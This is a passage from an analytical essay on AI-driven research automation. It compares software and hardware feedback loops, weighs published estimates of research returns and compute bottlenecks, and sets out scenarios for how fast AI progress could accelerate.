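Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine lags, returns and ceilings into three scenarios that they consider fairly plausible, though they don't give probabilities. All three scenarios assume that AI does all the work in each loop that is running, so they mostly describe what happens after partial automation.

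In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so it accelerates only once AI and robots can also build chip factories. Long lags initially hold progress to about its 2020 to 2024 pace, but it eventually becomes extremely fast because the ceilings are so high.

The bumpy scenario starts with rapid software progress that slows after about three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about six years of progress at a threefold annual rate. Improvements in chip technology and chip production start slowly but then become the main source of progress. By that point, AI would already be well beyond human ability.

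In the rapid scenario, software advances by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the time it takes to design and make chips, so hardware progress is already fast when software begins to level off.

The scenarios differ mainly in how far software advances on its own. Hardware overtakes software early only in the gradual scenario, with help from chip production. The authors note that the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, have received little strategic attention.

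If the software loop stalls, a lead in hardware could revive it. Better chips allow software improvements that were impossible before, either because the methods suit the new designs or because they need more computing power. It would then be hard to tell which loop had caused the later software progress.

### Can software run far ahead of hardware?

Some researchers expect AI progress to require hardware, spending and algorithms to grow together. Others think software alone could produce a lot of progress on existing chips. When the hardware loop overtakes the software loop depends heavily on who is right.

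Software progress may depend on hardware growing with it. Software has improved fast only while computing power was also growing fast, so nobody has seen how it progresses when the supply of chips is fixed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, guest author Henry Josephson describes a University of Chicago team's small experiments and survey of past algorithmic advances. The team found that researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the largest advances, which could not simply be scaled up from small versions.

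Figures from AI companies also suggest that the software loop would fade quickly without more chips. Ho and Whitfill use them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to calculate an r of only about 0.3 when computing power stays fixed, which matches the lower of the earlier estimates for labour alone.

Defenders of the software loop reply that laboratories with fast-growing computing power had little reason to use it sparingly. Some software progress also doesn't depend on larger training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, though for a fixed and very modest target.

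The GPT-2 example is good evidence that small models can benefit from new methods. It is weaker evidence that researchers could have found those methods on a fixed stock of chips, because many came from laboratories whose computing power was growing rapidly. The example is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which suggests that the rate of improvement depends on which small models one measures.

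The case for the software loop is that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether this is enough to sustain acceleration while people still do some of the research.

The model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Because tasks complement each other, neither kind of progress can replace the other. The remaining human tasks limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone means the same AI workforce must cover more tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns on both are above 1.

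Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get 92% a year, giving most attention to how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. Research staff have grown by 86%, and dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Attributing 46% of the horizon's growth to software gives returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

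Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulated ranges only span the published evidence. Still, the result makes a software-only acceleration hard to dismiss. The outcome depends most on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

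Two things weaken this as evidence that software can outpace hardware. First, the model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out what experiments and training runs need, which is what the other side considers scarce. Second, the capability estimate may be too high. It implies that the human share of research work, with chips improving as usual, shrinks at a continuous rate of about 250% a year. Anthropic's figures for work done with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, imply a rate of about 70%. Using that rate would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to just under 1. Five months of data from one company is thin evidence, but the figures are measured directly from research work rather than inferred from test tasks.

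The simulations also give one reason to favour hardware. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them, so the usual limit is the amount of AI labour available, which better chips would also increase. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed, arguing that chips are unlikely to join the feedback loop on short timescales.

Epoch AI's argument about bottlenecks, which Forethought quotes, allows for a middle position in which software progress accelerates until computing power limits it. How long that takes depends on how well labour can replace experiments, and Epoch AI admits that no good estimate exists. The evidence fits this position better than either extreme. Software can run ahead for two or three years almost by default, because few chips designed with AI's help arrive sooner than that. There is much less evidence that software could gain a lead of several orders of magnitude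 on a fixed stock of chips.

### Conditions that favour hardware

Slow automation helps hardware most directly, because it leaves time for new chips to arrive. With a two-year lag, hardware overtakes software after 4.7 years in the basic illustration and after almost 9 if automation is gradual. In Davidson's earlier simulations, AI took a median of 4.3 years to go from automating a fifth of research tasks to automating all of them. At that speed, software would still be ahead when partial automation ended. Chip research must also keep up during the slow period. The extra time doesn't help hardware if AI automates only software research.

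If returns to software research are low (r = 0.5), the hardware loop overtakes the software loop sooner, after 3.3 years including the lag. But returns to software and hardware research probably rise and fall together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill observe that if extra intelligence does little for research, every loop is weaker. In line with this, they estimate a 50% chance that software alone would sustain acceleration, and a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would. So when software alone falls short, adding chip technology is enough only about half the time.

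Scarce computing power for experiments has a similar effect, with the hardware loop overtaking the software loop at 3.5 years when only thinking increases. The scarcity may be growing, because AIs doing research run on the same chips as the experiments they design. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They also think electricity, capital or economic growth may eventually limit the supply of computing power. If companies could no longer relieve a shortage by buying more chips, better chips would be the main way left to run more experiments.
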